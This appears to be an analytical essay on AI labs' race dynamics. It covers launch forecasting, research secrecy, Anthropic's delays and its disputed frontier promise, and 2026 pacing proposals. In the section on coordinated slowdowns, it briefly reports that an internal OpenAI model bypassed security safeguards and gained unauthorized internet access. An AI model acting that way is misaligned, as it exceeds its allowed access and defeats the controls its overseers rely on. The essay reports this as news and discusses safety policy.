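Compute may be the best place to start. Davidson points out that labs can see roughly how many chips their competitors have, but algorithmic progress is much harder to observe from outside.

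The lab would then ask forecasters to predict each indicator under several launch options. They might expect the world to spend $100 billion on frontier research next year after a quiet launch and $102 billion after a heavily advertised one. In the simple model of investment used for ChatGPT, a lasting 2 percent rise brings powerful AI about a week closer. In Gan's calibration, losing a week of safety research would raise a 10 percent chance of catastrophe to about 10.2 percent. The lab could weigh that increase against the customers it would lose by advertising less. Each of these steps is very uncertain, but by writing them down the lab could see which assumption matters most.

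The forecasters would also have to separate the effect of a launch option from the reasons for choosing it. A lab is more likely to delay a model that disappoints it, and such a model would alarm rivals less whenever it came out. Forecasters who don't know how good the model is may therefore expect little acceleration after a delay simply because the delay suggests a weak model. Showing them the model's test results beforehand would help. When the options differ only slightly, such as launching two weeks earlier or later, the lab could choose between them at random and tell the forecasters that it will.

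A lab can later check its predictions only for the option it chose. If OpenAI had waited six months to launch GPT-4, nobody could have observed the effects of launching it in March.

But small effects would take a long time to detect. Suppose forecasters typically miss next year's research spending by 10 percent. They would then need about 100 comparable launches, more than any lab has, to distinguish a 2 percent effect from no effect, because random errors shrink only with the square root of the number of cases. A 20 percent effect could be detectable after one launch. Comparing spending with forecasts could therefore have detected a very large reaction to GPT-4, but it could not have settled a disagreement like the one between Christiano and Habryka about a difference of a few weeks.

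Rivals' internal records would be better evidence of a launch's effect than their total spending. Google's managers know whether they brought forward a release or shortened its testing because of ChatGPT. Labs can't easily share such plans with each other, since competition law discourages rivals from coordinating launches, but a government institute or an independent reviewer could collect them in confidence a year later. The collector could then publish how often a launch had changed a competitor's schedule, without naming the companies.

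### Whether it belongs in a safety framework

Cost is not a serious obstacle. Several dozen good forecasters working for a few weeks would cost a tiny fraction of what a lab spends on training a model. Some launch options are also cheap. For example, a lab can release the same chatbot without holding a launch event or announcing each new record in user numbers. OpenAI's doubts about quiet launches suggest that this may not help much, but the only way to find out is to compare forecasts with results.

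Deciding what a lab should do with the answer is harder. If tests show that a model can help someone build a biological weapon, the lab knows roughly which safeguards it needs. There is no comparable safeguard for a product found to bring powerful AI two weeks closer. The lab could delay the product, but a competitor might then launch one instead. Nobody has proposed how many weeks would be too many, and any limit would be hard to defend while experts still disagree about whether faster progress is always worse.

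A vague estimate could also weaken the rest of the framework. A lab whose model failed a security test might argue that launching it would reduce an overhang or protect democracies' lead, and that these benefits outweigh the failure. Anthropic concentrates on a few dangers because it thinks analyzing many more would spread its efforts too thin. Acceleration arguably meets two of its criteria, high potential damage and a clear role for AI, but every danger added takes attention away from those that evaluators can test for directly.

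Publishing a forecast also has a drawback. If a lab announced that its next product would lead Google to spend another $10 billion out of fear, investors would read the announcement as an advertisement, and it might help cause the spending it predicted. The lab could avoid this by giving the forecast to its board and an outside reviewer before the launch and publishing it a year later.

These objections apply more strongly to a pass-or-fail threshold for acceleration than to a forecast of it. The case for requiring a forecast is strongest when a lab justifies a launch by its marginal risk, because the lab is then already making a claim about what rivals would do. Anthropic's policy already requires board approval and a comparison with competitors in that case. Anthropic could add to that comparison an estimate of how much the launch will speed up its rivals.

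## What labs keep unpublished to avoid speeding up rivals

A lab that doesn't want to speed up its rivals can keep its research unpublished. Publishing a result can show rivals how to do something, that it is possible, or that people will pay for it. Releasing a product also shows that something is possible and that people will pay for it, even if the method stays secret, so rules about papers can prevent only part of the speedup.

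Suppose a rival sees ten ways to build a new kind of assistant, each costing $100 million to try. It thinks there is a 30 percent chance that one of them works, which would earn it $1.5 billion, and a 70 percent chance that none does. Each attempt has a 3 percent chance of success, for an expected return of $45 million, so the rival tries nothing. Then another lab launches such an assistant and profits greatly without explaining how it works. The rival now knows that one of the ten methods works and can expect to spend about $550 million finding it. It would have spent $100 million if the lab had published the method, so secrecy adds about $450 million to the rival's costs but doesn't stop it from building the assistant.

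*Publication decisions for large language models*, an essay on how other developers copied OpenAI's GPT-3, estimates that OpenAI's disclosure of its training settings saved anyone copying the model about 8 percent of the computing cost, and saved EleutherAI, a group of mostly part-time researchers, about two weeks. If OpenAI had also published its training code, EleutherAI might have saved two months and Meta two weeks. Leading labs already had their own code, and according to the essay, code published a year or more late probably wouldn't save them even a month. These are one person's best guesses, but they suggest that secrecy about methods mainly slows developers who are behind.

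### Policies before GPT-4

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. MIRI went further that November and stopped publishing most of its research by default. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, explained that a better theory of how to align AI might also help people build more capable AI. He gave interval arithmetic as an example of mathematics that keeps track of rounding errors but doesn't make computers faster. Probability theory can't recognize a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which of these its own ideas would resemble.

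Soares also said that researchers had been avoiding ideas they might later regret sharing, and that they thought more freely in closed meetings. He expected the policy to make hiring, fundraising and getting feedback harder. MIRI had no products to protect, so commercial rivalry can't explain its secrecy. But some of its reasons had little to do with danger, such as saving time on explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders.

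OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, along with the training code and dataset, when it announced the model in February 2019, because it was worried about misuse. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it said people might use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others or write spam. It published a paper and a small version with 124 million parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

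By then, students at two universities had replicated GPT-2. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, report that a group at Brown University published its copy, partly to show that replication was feasible. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who later led Conjecture, decided against publishing his after talking to other researchers. OpenAI had not known how quickly other labs would build something similar, and it could learn little about most attempts to copy the model. Solaiman and colleagues therefore wanted labs to talk to each other before publishing, since the effect of one lab's decision often depends on what the others do.

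Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 on public forums, though with little technical understanding, and attributed these discussions to press coverage of the model's launch. EFF, a digital rights group, criticized OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. In its GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI also told readers who were excited about cutting-edge language models that it was hiring.

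Two years later, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, universities and campaign groups, tried to write norms for the whole field. Its *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations. Researchers should report what their work contributes, what harm it might do and how much computing power it took, and discuss such harms routinely. Research managers should review possible harms earlier and praise people who find them. Conferences should judge how seriously authors have considered the consequences, and send risky papers to a separate panel that could ask for redactions or a staged release.

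These norms would not have covered ChatGPT's effect on investment. Partnership on AI largely left out how research is funded and turned into products, although it noted that the line between publishing research and deploying a product is often unclear in AI. The advice to report the computing power used could even help rivals, who could use the figure to estimate what a result costs.

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), which covers information that could bring AGI sooner, comes closest to treating attention to a technique as a leak. It divides projects into secret, private and public ones, and makes secrecy the default for any new technical idea that might improve AI capabilities. Employees may not reveal that Conjecture uses, or is even interested in, a technique for training models faster. This applies even to techniques that other people have already published, because Conjecture's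 interest would draw attention to them. By that standard, almost every successful AI product leaks something, since its success draws attention to the techniques behind it.

Conjecture also calculated how likely a group is to keep a secret. If 30 people know a secret and each has a 99 percent chance of keeping it, the chance that all of them do is 74 percent. At 95 percent each, it falls to 21 percent. Secrets are harder to keep in a large lab. Even if 1,000 people are each 99.9 percent reliable, the chance is 37 percent, and many of them will eventually get an offer from a competitor.

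In March 2023, Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* said that the company generally did not publish work on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It also promised to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities "even without publication". Anthropic thereby acknowledged that a demonstration can speed up rivals, but it gave no test for deciding which demonstrations to avoid.

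### The GPT-4 report

Six days later, OpenAI released GPT-4 with a 98-page report. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size and other details of its architecture, as well as the hardware, computing power, dataset construction and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Four years earlier, it had withheld GPT-2 itself but disclosed its size.

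*Tracing the Evolution of Information Transparency for OpenAI's GPT Models* (Xu and Mustafaraj, 2024) compares nine documents about OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-4, along with the company's usage policies. Over time, OpenAI explained the models' limitations and intended uses more clearly but revealed less about how it developed the models.

OpenAI still told rivals a great deal about what GPT-4 could do. It reported that the model scored around the top 10 percent on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor had scored around the bottom 10 percent. On prompts from real users, human raters preferred GPT-4's answers to the older model's 70 percent of the time. OpenAI also showed that it could forecast the result of a very expensive training run from cheap ones, using the formula

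L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the computing power used in training and L is the model's error at predicting the next word. The constant c is a floor that more computing power can't lower, and b is negative, so the error approaches the floor as C grows. OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and it predicted GPT-4's final error accurately.

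That result may be more useful than the model's architecture to someone deciding whether to pay for a huge training run, because it lowers the risk of wasting the money. OpenAI had a safety reason to publish it, since a lab can prepare for a model's abilities if it knows them in advance. Researchers had already published similar formulas, but the GPT-4 report confirmed that the pattern held for one of the largest models anyone had trained.

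### Competition or safety

Partnership on AI warned in 2021 that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a lab was withholding research for safety or to protect its intellectual property. OpenAI gave both reasons for withholding research, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, called them "self evident" in an interview with The Verge quoted by downes.ca.

Sutskever was more specific a month later, in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023). Asked whether safety or the need for money had led OpenAI to close its models, he answered that the models were not yet capable enough for safety to be the reason, and that AI was "in the competitive phase". He expected safety to become the obvious reason as models improved. He was talking about releasing models, not about what to put in a report, but his answer is still the best direct evidence that competition mattered more than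 safety at the time.

Outsiders rarely get such a frank answer, so they have to judge by what a lab does:

| What the lab has | If it mainly fears competitors | If it mainly fears speeding up the field |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Keeps them secret | Keeps them secret |
| Record scores and impressive demonstrations | Publicizes them | Plays them down |
| Training details that an auditor would keep confidential | Has little reason to share them | Shares them |
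| Ideas for stronger models that it will never use | Doesn't mind publishing them | Keeps them secret |

Secrecy about training methods doesn't show whether a lab is motivated by competition or safety. OpenAI's decision to publish GPT-4's exam scores points toward competition. OpenAI also planned to give technical details to outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Doing so would point toward safety. Neither kind of disclosure settles the matter, because a lab may have other motives. A lab that mainly fears misuse can still publicize a bar exam score, since the score doesn't help spammers. *Publication decisions for large language models* adds that a lab may keep quiet about its models' abilities to avoid regulation.

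Companies can also have commercial reasons to publish. The same essay notes that Nvidia published the code for its Megatron language model but not the trained model. The code encourages people to train models on Nvidia's chips, whereas with the trained model, some of them wouldn't have needed to train their own.

### Safety research that also improves products

Some safety research makes models more useful, and people disagree about whether to publish it. The usual example is RLHF, the training method based on human ratings that OpenAI used to build ChatGPT.

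Anthropic maintains that RLHF was safety research. Its later methods, such as having one AI model supervise another's training, built on RLHF. Models trained this way are also more honest and better able to help with safety research. Anthropic adds that developers may invest more in safety if they see that it makes models more valuable. The best argument for publishing is that a safety method protects people only from the models that use it, so keeping it secret does nothing about rivals' models. Rivals are most likely to adopt a safety method if it also improves their products.

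On the other hand, rivals will certainly use the profitable part of a published method, while its safety benefit may disappear in more powerful systems. A lab also can't take a method back after publishing it. Soares thought that alignment and capabilities research were so closely related that researchers should treat many alignment ideas as possibly useful for capabilities until proven harmless.

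Suppose publishing a method brings powerful AI one week closer, which in Gan's calibration raises the danger by about 2 percent, and that the method makes any model trained with it 5 percent less dangerous. If the inventor publishes it and every lab adopts it, the total danger falls by about 3 percent. If the inventor keeps it secret and accounts for a fifth of the danger, the total falls by 1 percent. But if the method stops working on very powerful models, publishing it raises the danger by 2 percent, and keeping it secret does no harm. The argument over RLHF is therefore largely about whether it will still work on systems smarter than the people rating them. It also depends on how soon someone else would have developed RLHF, a question Christiano and Habryka never settled.

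Soares pointed out that the worry matters less if AGI is close, because a new theory would have little time to influence how people build it. A lab can also share its work selectively. OpenAI gave four research organizations access to the larger versions of GPT-2 under legal agreements. However, Solaiman and colleagues found that the agreements took extensive negotiation and that each additional partner made a leak more likely.

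### Disclosure and publicity in 2026

Leading labs still largely follow the pattern of the GPT-4 report. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) credits that report with setting a precedent, for OpenAI and the wider industry, of presenting benchmark scores, safety information and limitations together. Labs now publish more about risk, as Anthropic does in its long risk reports, but they reveal so little about training that Epoch AI has to estimate how much computing power their models used.

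Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, disclose more. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper on how it had trained the model to reason, but not the training data. Rivals could therefore learn the method as well as the fact that it worked.

Secrecy at the leading labs can encourage other developers to release their models openly. When Meta released a replica of GPT-3 in 2022, its researchers complained that restricted access to large models was holding back work on the models' flaws. BigScience, an international group, gave a similar reason for releasing its model BLOOM. *Publication decisions for large language models* predicted that such reactions would continue for at least five years. Developers have continued to release capable open models, most recently Kimi K3, but they may have commercial reasons for doing so.

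Laws mostly require labs to disclose more. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Neither law limits how prominently a company may advertise a record score. Consumer law forbids misleading claims, but rivals learn more from an accurate score than from an exaggerated one. Anthropic's voluntary 2023 promise about demonstrations is still the closest thing to a publication rule for launches.

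Some of the most useful information for rivals is financial, and a company that sells shares to the public has to publish it. Any competitor could read in Anthropic's prospectus how much customers were paying for its models and how much computing power the company had agreed to buy.

A lab could leave benchmark scores out of its announcements, in line with the forecasters' advice to launch GPT-4 quietly. But once a model is on sale, outsiders can test and rank it themselves. A lab could conceal more about a model it uses only internally, but the public and lawmakers would then know less about how powerful AI has become.

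## What happened when labs held products back

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and was using it by that summer. It didn't release Claude until March 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Anthropic says it held Claude back because it was worried about how other companies would respond, whereas labs usually hold a model back because somebody might misuse it.

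### The first Claude

In its March 2023 essay on AI safety, Anthropic briefly explained that it had decided to use Claude for safety research instead of releasing it, and was now deploying it because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This explanation is consistent with a fear of pushing rivals forward, but a lab that feared misuse might also wait until similar models were publicly available.

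Amodei was more direct on Nikhil Kamath's podcast in February 2026. As NDTV reported, he said Anthropic had feared an arms race that would leave it too little time to build AI systems safely. Once another company had started the race, Anthropic felt free to release its own model. He called the decision to hold the model back "very commercially expensive" and thought Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI because of it. He also said the world probably "gained a few months" from the delay.

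Anthropic's decision to hold back its product looks more expensive now than it could have in 2022. ChatGPT's popularity surprised nearly everyone, so Anthropic could not have guessed the size of the business it was giving up. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about 20 times Anthropic's, but nobody knows how much of that gap an earlier launch would have closed.

Holding products back delayed the investment boom by a few months, but it would have delayed powerful AI by less. If the boom started 15 weeks later, the calculation used earlier for the interval between ChatGPT and GPT-4 gives a delay to powerful AI of 2 days to 7 weeks. Amodei now considers even the models of 2023 too weak to have made a slowdown useful, so by his own later reasoning the extra time was of little use to safety research.

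How long one lab can delay a race depends on how many others could start it. Amodei recalled that a couple of other companies could also see how powerful the models were. If each company would launch after 12 months on average, independently of the others and with the same chance every month, the average wait for the first launch would be about 6 months with two such companies and less than two and a half months with five.

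Anthropic's restraint may have achieved even less, according to an unconfirmed story. A participant in an online discussion of the case said that OpenAI employees had found out what Claude could do, and put the chance at about 30 percent that OpenAI developed ChatGPT in large part because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration. No published document supports the story. If it is true, Anthropic gave its main rival the idea and left the market to it. But a public launch would have given the same information to OpenAI and many other companies.

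### A costly signal

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a CSET paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, treats the delay as a costly signal, meaning a statement or action that would hurt the sender if it failed to keep its word. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner distinguish four kinds of cost. A lab can tie its hands with a public commitment, or sink money into something like a testing facility at the start. It can accept installment costs, which fall due later. Or it can pay up front for something that may partly repay itself, such as a model that is easier to interpret. They counted withholding Claude as an installment cost because Anthropic was giving up future sales.

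Holding back a product is evidence of caution only if a less careful lab would have launched it. Suppose that holding back a chatbot costs $1 billion in lost sales, and that a reputation for caution is worth $400 million because it makes hiring easier. A lab that cares only about profit would launch. A lab that would also pay $700 million to avoid starting a race would wait, and outsiders would learn something about its motives. If the reputation were worth $1.2 billion, both labs would wait and outsiders couldn't tell them apart.

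Anthropic's delay had another weakness as a signal. Rivals had to know about it to respond, and Anthropic didn't explain it publicly until March 2023, when the race was already under way. The explanation could still help persuade regulators and job applicants that the company meant what it said, but it came too late to persuade OpenAI to wait as well.

The paper caused trouble at OpenAI because Toner was on its board. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner gave OpenAI some credit for publishing GPT-4's risks, but thought the launch of ChatGPT had overshadowed that effort and apparently led other companies to cut corners. They judged Anthropic more favorably. Axios reported in November 2023, citing other media, that the paper was one source of tension between the board and Sam Altman, who reportedly tried to have Toner removed over it. The board dismissed Altman that month, saying he had not been consistently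 candid with it. After employees revolted, he returned within days, and Toner left the board. The paper was evidently part of the quarrel, but no public evidence shows that it decided the board's vote.

CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, told Axios that Altman had often tried to reassure governments by pointing to the board's power to fire him. That power was also a costly signal, and it did badly in its first real test, because the board fired Altman but could not keep him out. Murdick said it was not yet clear how well such signals from companies were working. He also thought that people who wanted to release products quickly now had an advantage.

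### Had Anthropic promised not to push the frontier?

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and presented it as better than its competitors, some people who had followed the company accused it of breaking a promise. They believed it had committed not to push the frontier, which would mean releasing a model only after a competitor had released one about as capable. Such a rule would have made the 2022 decision a standing policy.

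Nobody has produced a public document that contains the promise. In a 2023 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Amodei said that Anthropic had not caused the recent acceleration. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, he said the company should not race ahead, build far bigger models than other companies or stir up excitement about them, and that it should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". A listener could easily take this to mean that Anthropic would stay slightly behind. But in a leaked pitch to investors, Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, tied further scaling to safety measures and did not require the company to stay behind anyone.

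The evidence for a promise comes from people's memories of private conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, came away from talking to Amodei believing that this was the company's policy. The writer Gwern Branwen recalled discussing it with Amodei at some length in late October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT. As Branwen understood the plan, Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for its research, give the public access only to second-best ones, and wait for someone else to move first. A critic of the company has reported that another early investor, Nishad Singh, had the same impression, but that account is secondhand.

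Anthropic employees remember it differently. One who had tried to understand the company's strategy before joining never got the impression that it would refuse to advance the state of the art, only that it would think carefully about when to release models and would improve them for the sake of safety research. Other employees said in conversation that staying behind the frontier might have been a priority for a while but was never an explicit commitment. One participant in the argument reported that an unnamed staff member had called the promise widespread in 2022, but an employee who saw that person's message replied that the report misdescribed it.

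Anthropic's defenders pointed out that Claude 3 hardly advanced the frontier. On most tests it did only slightly better than the year-old GPT-4, and it did worse than a newer version of GPT-4. Critics answered that, if so, Anthropic's claim to have beaten its competitors was misleading.

The investor pitch is also less damning than it looks, because Amodei could have told Moskovitz and the investors different parts of a single plan to train the best model in the world and sell only the second best. Investors might pay billions for a company that refuses to sell its best product, since OpenAI has raised far more while advising investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

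The recollections agree well enough that Amodei probably did describe something like this as his plan in 2022, but memories of conversations can't settle whether he promised it. Critics have a stronger complaint that doesn't depend on his exact words. They say people who feared an AI race were more willing to fund Anthropic or work there because they thought it would not lead one, and that Anthropic did little to correct them. A company that changes such a plan because ChatGPT has changed the industry can say so openly.

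Even a promise by Anthropic not to release the leading model, if kept, would have prevented only part of the speedup. In September 2023, its best public model, Claude 2, was clearly weaker than GPT-4, yet Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion. Rivals learn little about what AI can do from a second-best model, but it can bring its maker money for research and take customers from the leader, who then has a reason to hurry. Anthropic's models now regularly lead the field, so it no longer follows any such rule. Its current safety policy includes promises that depend on competitors' behavior, but these do not replace the rule.

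### Mythos Preview and the investors

In April 2026, Anthropic again kept a model from general release. Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations so they could strengthen their defenses. The worry this time was that customers might use the model to break into computers, rather than that rivals would speed up, as in 2022.

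Anthropic kept quiet about Claude in 2022, but it had to explain why it restricted Mythos Preview. In doing so, it publicly revealed that it had built a model it considered too dangerous to sell freely. Withholding a model can draw more attention to it, as happened with GPT-2 in 2019, and rivals learn what is possible even if they never get to use the model.

Restricting the release of Mythos Preview did not deter investors from funding Anthropic. The company's valuation more than doubled between its February funding round and the one in May, after the release. Its annualized revenue more than tripled, however, so the ratio of valuation to revenue fell from about 27 to about 21. It is not clear that investors paid extra for a model few customers could use. But the ratio had already been falling as the company grew, and it might have fallen further without Mythos Preview.

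Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up. The company also postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November 2026 until at least January. Anthropic had gone public that November, so investors could react within hours. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened on November 30.

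The rise in the share price is weak evidence that investors like restraint. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) gives a price of $98.85 after a rise of about 8 percent, which puts the previous close near $91.50. The shares had been below $83 the week before, so they had already gained more than 10 percent before the announcement, and another 8 percent was not remarkable for such a new and volatile stock. Nolan also describes rumors over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI against encryption. Some buyers may have cared more about that than about the delay.

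Investors may still have good reason to welcome slower releases. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests in its subtitle that spending billions on a race for the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model for only four months, but at the rate it was earning, it would have needed about ten to recoup the research and development spending of the four months before its release. If every lab released new models less often, each model would have longer to earn back its development costs, which could make the labs more profitable and bring more investment into the field.

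### Asking for a way to slow down together

A lab that holds back a product alone loses customers, and a rival can end the delay at any time by releasing its own. Under the main proposals of 2026, several labs, or all of them, would therefore slow down together.

In July, employees of the leading labs published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported on July 28 that the signatories included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The number of signatories later reached 1,171. They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing this work, but did not say that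 anyone should slow down yet.

The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, all of whom help decide how fast the field moves. When they say that competition keeps them from slowing down, they are describing from experience the trap in Armstrong and colleagues' racing model. But by the standard of *Decoding Intentions*, signing was a weak signal, because it committed nobody to anything. John Schulman of Thinking Machines added in a personal comment that he would like labs to start designing pacing mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

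In his September essay, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside each lab. He also proposed that labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Democratic governments would also try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He argued that a coordinated slowdown would give labs time for safety work without taking away their commercial advantage or the United States' lead.

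According to Parekh, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed within hours, as did Elon Musk. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly all of them, did not agree, and Washington called the idea a hoax.

OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models that month because an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei insisted that neither an incident nor a credible fear of one prompted Anthropic's own delay in November. On the day he announced that delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how intelligent AI systems may become.

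### A wait that leaves sales alone

Under the most concrete proposal in Amodei's November essay, a lab that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. Labs have used models for smaller parts of this work for years. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

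The wait slows research but does not restrict sales. If a model passed its safety tests, the lab could sell it from the first day and use the revenue to raise more money. The lab just couldn't use the model in its own work on stronger models. In the meantime, the chips the model would have needed for that research could serve customers.

Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the wait, along with other measures that Parekh lists. Amodei calls them all experiments, not permanent commitments.

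| Measure | Effect on research | Effect on sales |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Slows work that would use the newest model | None directly |
| Anthropic's own 14-day wait | The same for a shorter time, with safety and security work exempt | None directly |
| Pretraining of the next model moved to January or later | Delays one generation by at least six weeks | Probably delays that model's launch |
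| Pause in general release of new frontier models | Little direct effect | Holds back new products until misuse classifiers improve, while existing ones stay on sale |

The pause in releases most resembles what Anthropic did in 2022, because it is the only one of these measures that directly keeps a finished product from the public. But its purpose is to prevent misuse. Once the classifiers, which are programs that detect dangerous requests, work well enough, Anthropic can start selling again, regardless of how its rivals would respond.

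Making researchers wait before using a new AI model may not slow research by much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested such waits in the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI could speed up its own development. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep using the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse. If the old model lets research run at 80 percent of the speed the new one would allow, a 60-day wait loses 12 days of progress per generation, or 120 days over ten generations.

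In Gan's calibration, the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety research would cut the later hazard by 64 to 87 percent. The 126 days would cut it by about 30 percent and the 37 days by about 10 percent, if safety researchers learned at their usual rate throughout.

A successful product could also erase the time gained by waiting. The 14-day wait gained 37 days, which is more than Christiano's highest guess for how much ChatGPT shortened the time to AGI, but less than Habryka's lowest. If Habryka was right, one more release with an effect like ChatGPT's would erase that gain, and neither version of the wait would prevent such a release.

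### Who gains from a slower race

Karpf agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was telling investors about a $30 trillion market while its chief executive wrote about prudence. A rule that slows everyone equally suits the company in front. If Anthropic is three months ahead of a rival and both hold back each new model for 60 days, Anthropic keeps its lead. Both companies can also sell each model for longer before replacing it.

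Anthropic has some answers to this. According to Parekh, the proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would not burden a startup that is far behind, whereas a law written to keep out newcomers might. He also reports Amodei's point that six weeks is a long time when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but adds that at other times it doesn't.

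Other critics see self-interest in how little Anthropic is prepared to do alone. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, contrasts the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants for everyone with the 14 days he accepts for Anthropic. Häggström calculates a total delay of 84 days, assuming six more generations of Claude before the company loses control and no progress during each wait. He considers even that optimistic and thinks a lab that might destroy the world should stop whether or not others do. The Straits Times attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

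Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and he believes it can be safe. This is a reason not to stop altogether, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose to wait 14 days instead of 30. A longer wait by Anthropic alone would still have some value if rivals slow down somewhat when one lab does, as they do in Gan's model. It would also be a more convincing signal, since a lab that can keep working with its previous model gives up little in two weeks.

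Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that Anthropic, by staying in front, leads other companies to race toward superintelligence. Anthropic says it wants to lead so that they will copy its safety practices, which Amodei calls a race to the top. Amodei denies that his strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but he concedes in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. If so, Anthropic could keep some of its influence and put less pressure on its rivals by releasing only models that a competitor had already matched, as Moskovitz and Branwen thought it had planned to do in 2022. Amodei's five principles for legislation do not include such a rule.
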